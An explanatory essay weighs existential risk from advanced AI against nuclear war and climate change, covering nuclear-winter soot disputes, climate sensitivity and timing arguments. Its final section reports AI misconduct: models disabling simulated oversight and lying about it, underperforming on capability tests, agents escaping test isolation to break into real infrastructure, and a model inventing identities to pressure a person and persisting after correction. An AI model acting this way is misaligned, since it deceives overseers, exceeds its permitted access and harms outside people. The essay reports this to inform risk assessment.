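# Weighing the existential risk of advanced AI against climate change and nuclear war

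## What is being compared when AI is weighed against climate change and nuclear war?

People who study threats to humanity's survival disagree about how artificial intelligence ranks among them. Many consider advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work, at least as dangerous as nuclear war. Some also hope that it could protect humanity from nuclear war and climate change, and argue that this makes it worth building despite its own risks. They place most of this hope in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans, because it might solve scientific and diplomatic problems that people have been unable to solve. Opponents reply that AI is the greater danger and that building it should wait.

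### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines an existential catastrophe, in a commonly cited account, as either the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains that extinction alone would be too narrow a test, because humanity could survive and still lose most of what its future could have held. An all-out nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support. An oppressive regime with advanced technology might take lasting control of the world.

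The US Congress chose a narrower meaning in 2022. Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*) limits existential risk to outcomes that would cause human extinction. Lesser disasters fall under "global catastrophic risk", the risk of events that significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide.

There is no agreed threshold for a global catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cites one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another of 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. The main forecasting tournament on these questions also used 10%, but required the deaths to occur within five years, as its lead researcher explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan each killed about a fifth of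 humanity, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, but they took decades to do it, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify. The tournament counted a fall in the world population to below 5,000 as extinction.

These thresholds matter because someone can, without contradiction, give nuclear war a sizeable chance of killing a tenth of humanity and a tiny chance of permanently ending its prospects. It would be a mistake to compare the first probability with the chance of extinction from AI.

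### Building now, building later, never building

The world has three broad options: build advanced AI as soon as it can, delay building it and use the time to make it safer, or never build it. No single laboratory can make this choice for everyone, because if one developer stops, the others can continue.

Public debate often blurs the difference between delaying advanced AI and never building it. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI under a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait. A delay would postpone any good AI would do, while a permanent refusal would forgo it. Under Bostrom's 2013 classification, the refusal could itself count as an existential catastrophe. One of his four classes is permanent stagnation,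 in which humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly attain. If nobody can reach that level without advanced AI, then never building it means stagnating. Whether this argument is persuasive depends on whether one considers a long, decent, technologically modest future a disaster.

All three options carry risk. Critics of AI development have likened it to Russian roulette, where a person who declines to play is unharmed. Bostrom prefers to compare it to dangerous surgery for a heart patient. The operation may kill the patient at once, but the untreated disease will kill a little later, and about 170,000 people already die every day. His analogy corrects the roulette comparison by including the harm of declining, but it assumes that humanity is dying as the patient is. Individual people are dying, but humanity as a whole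 may not be, since new generations replace the old. The surgery analogy therefore fits best on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist anyway, and Bostrom explicitly adopts that view. On an impersonal view, which also counts the possible lives of people not yet born, the patient is the species, and it is much less clear that the species would die without surgery.

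### Hazards, yardsticks and rivals

People bring nuclear war and climate change into arguments about AI as hazards that AI might reduce or worsen, as benchmarks for how seriously to take the risk from AI, or as competitors for money and attention. Much confusion comes from switching between these uses. Only the first bears directly on whether to build advanced AI.

The best-known comparison of AI with other global risks is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories held that the world should treat the danger of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind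 and Anthropic. The sentence omits climate change and contains no probability, no claim that AI is more or less dangerous than nuclear war, and no advice on whether to build AI. Its stated aim, according to a preamble partly reproduced in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), was to "open up discussion".

Even signatories read the statement differently. Two days later, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he did not think AI could drive humanity extinct. He had signed because he would group AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons as risks that deserve serious effort without panic. The heads of the three companies signed and continued to develop AI. Someone can believe that a risk deserves priority and still favour any of the three options, because deciding how much care to take doesn't determine what to do.

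People often take such a comparison as a ranking of priorities. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* followed up an earlier poll in which 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. In the new sample, 36% of those who disagreed said other priorities mattered more, and climate change came up particularly often even though the statement never mentions it. Some thought it more urgent, and one wanted resources for AI diverted to it. The researchers noticed that people could take the statement's word "alongside" to mean equally important, roughly in the same class, or merely part of the same portfolio. A respondent who objects that AI is less urgent than climate change is giving a view on how to divide resources, and might still want advanced AI banned, or built quickly to help with clean energy.

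A side-by-side inventory of risks has a similar limit. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by the US research organisation RAND, summarises what researchers know about AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, and estimates their likelihood and consequences where feasible. This helps a government prepare for each hazard. To decide whether to build advanced AI, the government would also need to know how much it would change the likelihood of the other five hazards.

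### Why the larger risk can still be the better choice

An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the AI risk does not decide the matter alone. Suppose that, if nobody builds advanced AI, the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century is 20%, with 3 percentage points from nuclear war, 1 from climate change, and 16 from everything else, chiefly engineered pandemics and other new technologies. (The figures for nuclear war and climate change are well above the best-known published estimates.) Suppose also that building AI now carries a 10% chance of existential catastrophe at the outset, two and a half times the combined contribution of nuclear war and climate change.

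Humanity then has to survive both the arrival of AI and whatever hazards remain. If *a* is the risk from AI and *r* the remaining risk afterwards, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*). The break-even risk, shown in the last column of the table, depends on *r*. It is the highest probability of AI catastrophe at which building AI leaves the total risk no higher than the 20% from never building it.

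| Choice and its effect on other hazards | Risk from AI | Remaining risk | Total risk | Break-even AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never build | none | 20% | 20% | – |
| Build; AI cuts the other hazards to 5% | 10% | 5% | 14.5% | 15.8% |
| Build; AI removes only nuclear war and climate change | 10% | 16% | 24.4% | 4.8% |
| Build; AI changes nothing else | 10% | 20% | 28% | 0% |

Building advanced AI can lower total risk even if AI is by far a greater danger than nuclear war and climate change combined, provided it protects against most other hazards. If AI leaves the other hazards unchanged, building it raises total risk, even when AI is only half as dangerous as those hazards together. A ranking of the dangers would be identical in both cases. If *R* is the total risk without AI and *r* is the risk from other hazards once AI is built, the break-even risk from AI itself is (*R* − *r*) /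 (1 − *r*).

The row in which AI removes only nuclear war and climate change represents, taken literally, the claim that AI is worth its dangers because it could address those two threats. Eliminating both lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, so an AI risk of 5% already outweighs the benefit. Justifying an AI risk above 4% requires counting other hazards that AI could reduce or benefits besides safety.

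Counting benefits can change the answer. In that same row, humanity has a 75.6% chance of surviving the century if it builds AI and an 80% chance if it does not. If a catastrophe counts as zero, building has the higher expected value when the surviving future with AI is worth more than about 1.06 times the future without it. That 6% improvement is small for a technology that might cure most diseases. But this step assumes that better lives for survivors can make up for a greater chance that no one survives, and some ethical rules forbid that trade-off. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb for impersonal moral choices, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Under that rule, only the total-risk column matters. His 2026 paper takes the standpoint of people now alive and gives longer and better lives heavy weight against the risk. The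 two standards can therefore lead to opposite choices even with the same probabilities.

### State risk and transition risk

The table treats a century as a single block, but assessing the effect of building advanced AI later requires knowing how each risk behaves over time. Much of the later work uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks and transition risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition. A transition risk, sometimes called a step risk, arises once, in the passage from one condition to another.

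An asteroid strike is the standard example of a state risk. With no means of deflection, the chance of being hit by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029. Nuclear war is similar, since large arsenals could be used in any year that they exist. The usual measure is the background hazard, the yearly probability of existential catastrophe from everything except advanced AI. If it is constant, the invented 20% per century equals about 0.22% a year. Waiting ten years would then carry a risk of about 2.2%, and waiting fifty years about 10.6%.

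A transition risk of 10%, by contrast, is 10% whether humanity meets it in 2030 or in 2080, unless people become better or worse prepared in the meantime. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* concludes that state risks give people a reason to leave the dangerous condition soon, while a transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or delay. Waiting reduces the total risk if safety research lowers the transition risk faster than the background hazard accumulates, and otherwise increases it.

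*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that AI is a transition risk because superintelligence, once it exists, either causes a catastrophe or is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what is good for people. An aligned superintelligence would by definition not be a danger, and it would be powerful enough to prevent the other dangers. In both cases the total risk stops rising. The paper classes nuclear war and climate change as state risks, but it counts synthetic biology and advanced nanotechnology as transition risks, along with AI. It treats the risks from those two technologies as the strongest argument for developing superintelligence sooner, since on the estimates it uses, the yearly risk from nuclear war and climate change is too small to justify skipping a year of safety work.

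The sorting simplifies all three hazards. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the warming it has already caused would persist after emissions stopped, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the climate may pass tipping points beyond which change sustains itself. Disarmament, by contrast, could in principle end the danger from nuclear arsenals within a few years. An AI system that arrived after a climate tipping point would have to reverse the damage or help people live with it, which is harder than cutting emissions beforehand. A constant yearly hazard is therefore a poor model of climate change.

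The hazards also affect one another, which a simple sum of separate risks leaves out. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but expects it would badly weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats, which could include the arrival of advanced AI. If advanced AI were delayed and war broke out in the meantime, humanity might face the same transition with weaker institutions.

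For AI, the doubtful assumption is that the danger ends. Bostrom concedes that there may be no single launch, only a gradual spread of more capable systems through the economy, and expects his reasoning to apply anyway. It should apply if the risk lasts some years and then stops, but it applies less well if people keep building new systems, any of which could fail, or if the damage comes slowly. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at RAND, worries about incremental harms that wear down institutions and people's control over their own lives. He likens these harms to climate change.

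The Stanford economist Charles Jones models AI as a lasting hazard. In the version that SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024) describes, AI brings rapid growth but has a 1% chance of ending the world each year it runs. The chance of extinction is one in three over forty years and 63% over a century. Safety work before launch would help little unless it lowered the yearly risk, and much would depend on whether people could still switch the systems off.

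## How could nuclear war or climate change end civilisation?

Blast, burns and fallout from nuclear weapons could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave most of humanity alive. The argument that nuclear war threatens civilisation everywhere depends on a chain of events that scientists began to call "nuclear winter" in the 1980s. Burning cities send soot into the upper atmosphere, the soot dims the sun, harvests fail, and people far from the fighting starve. Climate change warms the planet and harms people over decades instead of weeks. Either could cause a global catastrophe, but it is much harder to show that either could permanently end humanity's prospects.

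### From detonations to famine

When a nuclear weapon explodes above a city, the flash of heat ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more fires by wrecking buildings and gas lines. If enough fuel burns at once, the fires can merge into a firestorm, a single column of hot rising air like those over Hamburg in 1943 and Hiroshima in 1945. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) lists the usual conditions for a firestorm: a burning area of at least 1.3 square kilometres, half the buildings on fire at the same time, at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre, and a wind below 3.6 metres per second.

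Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. Soot is dark, so it absorbs sunlight, heats the air around it and rises further. Smoke from the 2017 wildfires in British Columbia reached the stratosphere, which supports this part of the theory, though on a far smaller scale than a nuclear war.

In 2022 an international team of climate, crop and fisheries modellers estimated how many people could starve. They simulated six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, each entering the stratosphere during a one-week war in May. With 5 million tonnes, average temperatures over the world's cropland fell by up to 1.5°C, and the calories from major crops fell by 7% over the first five years. With 150 million tonnes, cropland cooled by almost 15°C and crop calories fell by about 90% in the third and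 fourth years. (In the last ice age, the planet as a whole was about 5°C colder than today.)

The team then worked out how many people each country could feed. They assumed that people would eat all stored food in the first year, that countries would stop trading food, and that half the grain now fed to animals would go to people. Each country would give as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, and the rest would get nothing. The last column of the table shows how many people would be without food at the end of the second year, out of a 2010 population of 6.7 billion.

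| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| US and allies against Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

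These death tolls depend heavily on what people do after the war. With 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion people could starve, but there would in principle be enough food for everyone if the world shared it equally, ate all the grain now fed to livestock and wasted nothing. With 150 million tonnes, there would not be enough food however it was shared. The model leaves out hardier crops, greenhouses and food grown without sunlight, which would lower the toll, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would raise it.

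Other harms seem small compared with famine. Soot in the stratosphere destroys ozone, and *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra skin-cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia. The deaths would continue for a century, because exposure to ultraviolet radiation permanently raises a person's risk.

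### How much soot would reach the stratosphere?

Researchers disagree most about the amount of soot. Hess compares two groups that simulated the same war, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty weapons as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One group, which includes the climate scientists Alan Robock and Brian Toon, estimated the fuel in the target cities from their population density. It then placed 5 million tonnes of soot directly into a climate model, at heights of about 9 to 13.5 kilometres. In the simulation, ozone fell by 20% to 50% over populated areas, and average surface temperatures were the lowest in a thousand years.

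Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated the fires. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), they found that the fires made 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain could remove it. Global temperatures changed only slightly and recovered within five years. When they instead put 5 million tonnes of soot at the height the other group had assumed, they got a similarly large cooling. The two groups used the same climate model and broadly agree on what a given amount of soot would do, but they disagree about how cities burn.

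Robock and colleagues replied that Reisner's team had simulated the wrong kind of city. The fuel data came from a suburb of Atlanta, and Robock's team calculated that the target area held 0.14 grams of fuel per square centimetre, far below the 4 grams needed for a firestorm. The simulated air was dry, so the simulation left out the heat released when clouds form, which can carry smoke higher. It also covered only 40 minutes of fire, while the wartime firestorms burned for hours.

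In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos team reported new runs with more fuel. It agreed that its simulation had produced no firestorm and that the effect of clouds needed more research. But it argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most buildings there are concrete, and when such buildings collapse, the rubble starves the fire of oxygen.

Simulating a fire is better than assuming how high its smoke will rise, but a dry Atlanta suburb represents the worst case poorly. A third study of the same war, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), suggests that the amount of cooling depends on what burns. Fires in dense city centres would cool the world by 1 to 1.5°C, according to ZME Science, while suburban fires would have little or no effect. The soot would affect the climate for about four years, not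 the 8 to 15 years estimated earlier.

More recent studies have mostly assumed the amount of soot. *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar* (Piacente, 2026) describes a University of Exeter simulation of a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. The simulation also starts with 5 million tonnes of soot, which cool the northern hemisphere by about 1°C in the first year and cause disruption for about six years. It helps show where the harm would fall, but it cannot settle the dispute over fires.

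Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) provide a more independent check in *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, using a Canadian climate model that nobody had applied to nuclear war before. They too found lasting global cooling with 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot. However, more than two-thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 kilometres and disappeared within a year. Doubling the total from 12 to 24 million tonnes multiplied the amount above that height by more than 2.5, so each tonne of soot may do more harm in a large war than in a small one.

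The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review requested by the US Congress, neither confirms nor rejects nuclear winter. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not link any war to a particular outcome. It found that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, but know much less about which weapons a war would involve, how modern cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Because each step depends on the one before, the uncertainty grows with each step. The committee wants several teams to run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming. A United Nations panel is due to deliver its own assessment in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

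The committee also found that plausible wars today are far smaller than those in studies from the 1980s. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, assuming countries would use about half their arsenals, while the scenario behind the 5.3 billion figure has 4,400. If soot were proportional to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes instead of 150 million. This is a rough estimate, because a warhead aimed at a missile silo makes far less soot than one aimed at a city. Sixty-eight million tonnes would still be enough to cause a terrible famine, but not obviously enough to make feeding everyone impossible.

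### Why billions of deaths need not mean extinction

If the worst case in the table is right, about 1.4 billion people would still have food at the end of the second year. That population would have to shrink by a further factor of about 270,000 to fall below 5,000, the forecasting tournament's threshold for extinction.

The survivors would also be spread unevenly. Australia and New Zealand do much better than most countries in the famine model, because most of the soot would come from the Northern Hemisphere and the ocean would soften the cooling. Australia's wheat harvest falls only slightly or even rises. The model treats all wheat as spring wheat and assumes that farmers can still get fuel and fertiliser, so this estimate may be too optimistic. Deaths from famine also tend to slow as a population shrinks, because the remaining food can feed a larger share of the survivors, so the last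 survivors would have to die in a different way from the first five billion people.

In his talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote a well-known book on existential risk, sees no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction, though he adds that arsenals are likely to grow. Toon is more worried. The announcement of his 2026 CISAC lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter*, gives estimates of the death toll ranging from no one to everyone on Earth. It compares nuclear winter to the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which drove about three-quarters of known species extinct, but calls the impact more extreme. Unlike humans, the species alive then also could not store grain, heat greenhouses or sail to a better climate.

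### Testing an estimate of 6 in a trillion

In 2024 an analyst published a forum estimate that puts the yearly risk of human extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion, or 1 in 170 billion. It combines two figures. The larger comes from multiplying three probabilities:

- a 1.31% chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, which comes from a forecasting website
- a 4.22% chance that such a war leaves the world unable to grow enough food, even if people share it well
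- a one-in-a-million chance that humanity then goes extinct.

Their product is 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 billion. The other figure, 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴, comes from extrapolating the death tolls of past wars to a war that kills everyone. The analyst then took the geometric mean of the two figures, which is the square root of one multiplied by the other.

The chance of nuclear use is uncontroversial because it is close to the historical rate of one year with nuclear attacks in the 79 years from 1945 to 2023. The chance of a global food shortage depends on the soot dispute. The analyst gave both sides equal weight, although their estimates of soot per kiloton differ by a factor of almost 70. The dispute matters enormously for the number of deaths but rather little for the estimated chance of extinction, which would rise only 24-fold even if every nuclear war caused a global shortage.

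The one-in-a-million figure matters far more, and its justification is weak. The analyst chose it because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. That gives the chance that a mammal species dies out in an ordinary year, but the calculation requires the chance that humans die out after global agriculture has failed. A guess by Luke Oman, who has modelled nuclear winter, gives some independent support for a low number. He put the risk of extinction from 150 million tonnes of soot at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. That is still 10 to 100 times higher than the analyst's figure, though it assumes more soot than the 84 million tonnes the analyst treated as the threshold for a global food shortage.

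The estimate also depends on the type of average used. Very small numbers pull a geometric mean down sharply. Someone who thought each method equally likely to be right would use the ordinary average, which is 47 times higher. We also may not be able to learn much from past wars about a kind of war that has never happened. The table shows how changing these choices affects the estimate.

| Assumptions | Risk per year | Risk per century |
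|---|---|---|
| As published | 5.9 × 10⁻¹² | 6 in 10 billion |
| Ordinary average of the two figures | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 in 100 million |
| Three-step calculation only | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 in 100 million |
| Three-step calculation, with extinction at 1 in 10,000 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 in a million |
| Three-step calculation, with extinction at 1 in 100 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 in 10,000 |

The estimate in the last row is almost a million times higher than the one in the first. I take it as a pessimistic case, since nothing in the famine research suggests a 1% chance of extinction. But giving that case even a 1% chance of being right produces an estimate about 9,000 times higher than the published one. The evidence suggests that extinction from nuclear war is very unlikely, but it cannot support a number as precise as 6 in a trillion.

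The first two steps of the same calculation give about a 1 in 1,800 chance each year, or 5% over a century, of a nuclear war after which the world cannot grow enough food.

### How hot could the climate become?

The risk from climate change depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit, how strongly the climate responds, and how much damage the warming does. The UN Environment Programme's 2025 *Emissions Gap Report* projected that by 2100 the world would be up to 2.8°C warmer than in pre-industrial times under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C warmer if countries keep their pledges.

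Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The doubling alone would add about 1.2°C, but feedbacks such as extra water vapour and changes in cloud add more. Ord explains that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) long gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a one-in-six chance of a higher figure. The panel has since narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, and now puts the chance of more than 5°C at about one in twenty.

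The effects of emissions and climate sensitivity on warming multiply. If *S* is the sensitivity and *C* is the concentration of carbon dioxide in parts per million, the eventual warming is roughly *S* × log₂(*C*/280), where 280 is the pre-industrial concentration. The table uses about 540 parts per million for a middling emissions path and about 935 for RCP 8.5, the highest of the standard emissions scenarios. It leaves out other greenhouse gases, and the full warming would take centuries.

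| Sensitivity | Warming at 540 ppm | Warming at 935 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 2.4°C | 4.3°C |
| 3°C | 2.8°C | 5.2°C |
| 4°C | 3.8°C | 7.0°C |
| 5°C | 4.7°C | 8.7°C |

The worst warming projections assume both high emissions and a highly sensitive climate. Ord argues that the world is clearly not on the high-emissions RCP 8.5 path, which many dire predictions assume, and that the existential risk from climate change has therefore fallen. Some of that fall comes from people cutting emissions, and the rest from learning that the climate was probably never as sensitive as the worst estimates allowed. Warming of almost 5°C is still possible, even on the middle emissions path.

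### From warming to collapse

A 2017 analysis by Chuang Zhao and colleagues found that each degree Celsius of global warming lowers maize yields by about 7% and wheat yields by about 6% if farmers do not adapt. Another 1.5°C would therefore cut maize yields by roughly 11%. That would raise food prices and increase hunger, especially if several major exporters had bad harvests in the same year, but it is far less than the 90% loss in the worst nuclear winter. The decline would also be gradual enough for farmers to change crops or move.

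**Heat.** People cool themselves by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that about 7°C of warming would make some regions uninhabitable without cooling, and that 11 to 12°C would make the places where most people now live uninhabitable too. Later experiments suggest that people can tolerate less heat and humidity than they assumed, so dangerous heat will spread well before warming reaches 7°C. Cooler regions would remain habitable even in extreme cases.

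The melting of the Greenland ice sheet, one of the best-known climate tipping points, would raise the sea by about 7 metres, though over many centuries. A collapse of the Atlantic current that warms Europe could disrupt rainfall and harvests much sooner. One simulation suggests that low ocean clouds could break up above about 1,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, adding about 8°C of warming. That concentration is more than twice the level in a middle-of-the-range emissions scenario.

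Hunger and migration caused by climate change could destabilise governments, including those with nuclear weapons. In a 2019 survey led by Katharine Mach, experts estimated that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the previous century. They considered poverty and weak government more important, but expected climate's influence to grow with further warming.

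Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers have neglected these extreme outcomes. They found that IPCC reports give warming of 3°C or more too little attention relative to its likelihood, and called for research into how famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease might combine. Matthew Burgess and colleagues replied that researchers have, if anything, overused high-emission scenarios. These claims can both be true, because there are thousands of studies of what RCP 8.5 would do to crops or coastlines, but few of how a society would break down at 3 or 4°C. The lack of research justifies doing more, but it isn't evidence that collapse is likely.

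Direct extinction looks very unlikely by any of these routes. Warming takes decades, cold regions become milder, and the Earth was more than 10°C hotter about 50 million years ago, when mammals flourished. The present warming is much faster than most natural changes, and many species may not keep up. But humans already live everywhere from deserts to the Arctic, and no known process would make all of these places unlivable.

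### Risk factors

Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for a danger that makes other dangers worse. Nuclear war is one example, since it could leave the world less able to contain an engineered pandemic. Climate change may be another, if it makes war between nuclear powers more likely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could disrupt food, water, power and finance far from the fighting, and overwhelm governments when people most need them. Speakers at Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) had the same concern about global supply chains.

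A rough calculation shows how large the indirect risk from nuclear war could be. Suppose the direct risk of extinction from nuclear war is 0.001% over a century, and the chance of a war severe enough to cause a global food shortage is 5%, as in the forum estimate. Suppose also that such a war would raise the risk of existential catastrophe from other causes by 10 percentage points, from 16% (the invented figure used earlier) to 26%. The indirect contribution is then 5% of 10 points, or 0.5 points, which is 500 times the direct contribution.

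If climate change raised the chance of such a war from 5% to 6%, it would add another 0.1 points without directly killing anyone. A list that assigns each catastrophe to its final cause would record those 0.1 points under pandemics or other technologies, and give climate change almost nothing. A list that measures how much safer the world would be without climate change would count them under climate change. Both lists could be correct, so a single percentage for "the risk from climate change" means little unless the reader knows which method produced it. Percentages from the second kind of list cannot be added together, because the same catastrophe may count under climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

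The argument's weak point is the figure of 10 percentage points, which nobody has measured. The analyst who made the forum estimate complains that people often turn to vague indirect effects once research has shown the direct risk is small. The indirect effect could even be negative, since a war that destroyed advanced industry might delay other dangerous technologies. Still, leaving it out amounts to assuming it is zero, which seems less plausible than most positive values.

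### What recovery would need

After a nuclear war, the main task would be to get through the first decade. Most of the soot would be gone by the end of it, although the oceans might stay cool for longer. Survivors would need food that does not depend on normal harvests, and enough seed, fuel and working machinery to farm again when the sunlight returned. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could feed its population from factories if outdoor farming became impossible. It concludes that this seems feasible with some advance warning, mainly by growing protein-rich microbes, though people would need other foods or supplements for a complete diet. The plan relies on today's factories, infrastructure and supply chains, so it would work better in a country that had not been bombed.

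Climate change would leave more of that industry and knowledge intact, but the old climate would not return on its own for thousands of years. Recovery would mean moving farms and cities to suit a hotter world, or removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. If societies had already collapsed, survivors would have a smaller supply of easily extracted coal and oil than the people who first industrialised, and burning what remained would add to the warming.

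## How could advanced AI do so, and what is the evidence?

Nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases do their damage through physical processes that scientists can model. Software cannot do physical damage directly, so advanced AI could end civilisation only through something else, such as a disease, a weapon, or control over the systems that keep people alive. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), most discussions concentrate on two routes. In one, an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and nobody can stop it. In the other, people using AI cause mass death, deliberately or by accident.

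*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) adds a slower route, the gradual loss of human control that Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND worries about. This could happen without any single system misbehaving, which makes it hard to say what would count as evidence of it.

### Systems that nobody can stop

The argument for the first route needs five things to be true:

1. Training gives a system goals that differ from what its makers intended.
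2. The system becomes capable enough to escape human control.
3. It has, or can get, enough access to do serious harm.
4. It resists correction, and people fail to regain control.
5. What it does next kills everyone or permanently disempowers them.

The first step has the best support. Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour rather than writing in goals line by line, so a system can learn something other than what they intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly.

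Neither mistake did any harm. The worry is that a far more capable system with a mistaken goal would resist attempts to fix it. The usual argument, known as instrumental convergence, is that a system would not need to hate people or fear death to resist, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, gathers resources and prevents others from changing the goal.

Some laboratory results fit this prediction. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Others scored worse on tests of their abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. But telling a model to put its goal above everything else encourages this kind of behaviour, so these experiments are better evidence of what models can do under pressure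 than of how often they would do it in ordinary use.

On the second step, Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that existing systems could not yet cause an irreversible loss of control. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete all the steps needed to copy themselves onto new hardware. But the length of the tasks they could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

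A system might not have to be superintelligent, either. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, suggest that millions of AI systems at roughly human level could be dangerous enough if people had put them in charge of much of the economy and many weapons. In that case the third step would be a human decision. An agent that can run code and rent computers has many more ways to do harm than a customer-service chatbot, and companies have commercial reasons to deploy such agents.

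### The incidents of 2026

Until recently, almost all the evidence for these steps came from experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls isolating them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the Hugging Face break-in to 11–13 July and OpenAI's detection of suspicious internal activity to 19 July. OpenAI said the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

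Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during similar tests. In some of the year's incidents, agents deliberately got past a barrier. In others, testers had left an internet connection open while telling the models that everything around them was a simulation. An agent that attacks a real company because it believes the company is simulated has made a factual error, which is less alarming than knowingly ignoring a limit.

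Another Anthropic case is harder to explain that way. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the company's Mythos 5 model invented identities to pressure a real person into approving harmful software. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), Anthropic found it "very difficult" to shift the model from its attack, even after telling it it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. This bears on the fourth step because the model kept going after correction. Anthropic said its newer models are less likely to do this.

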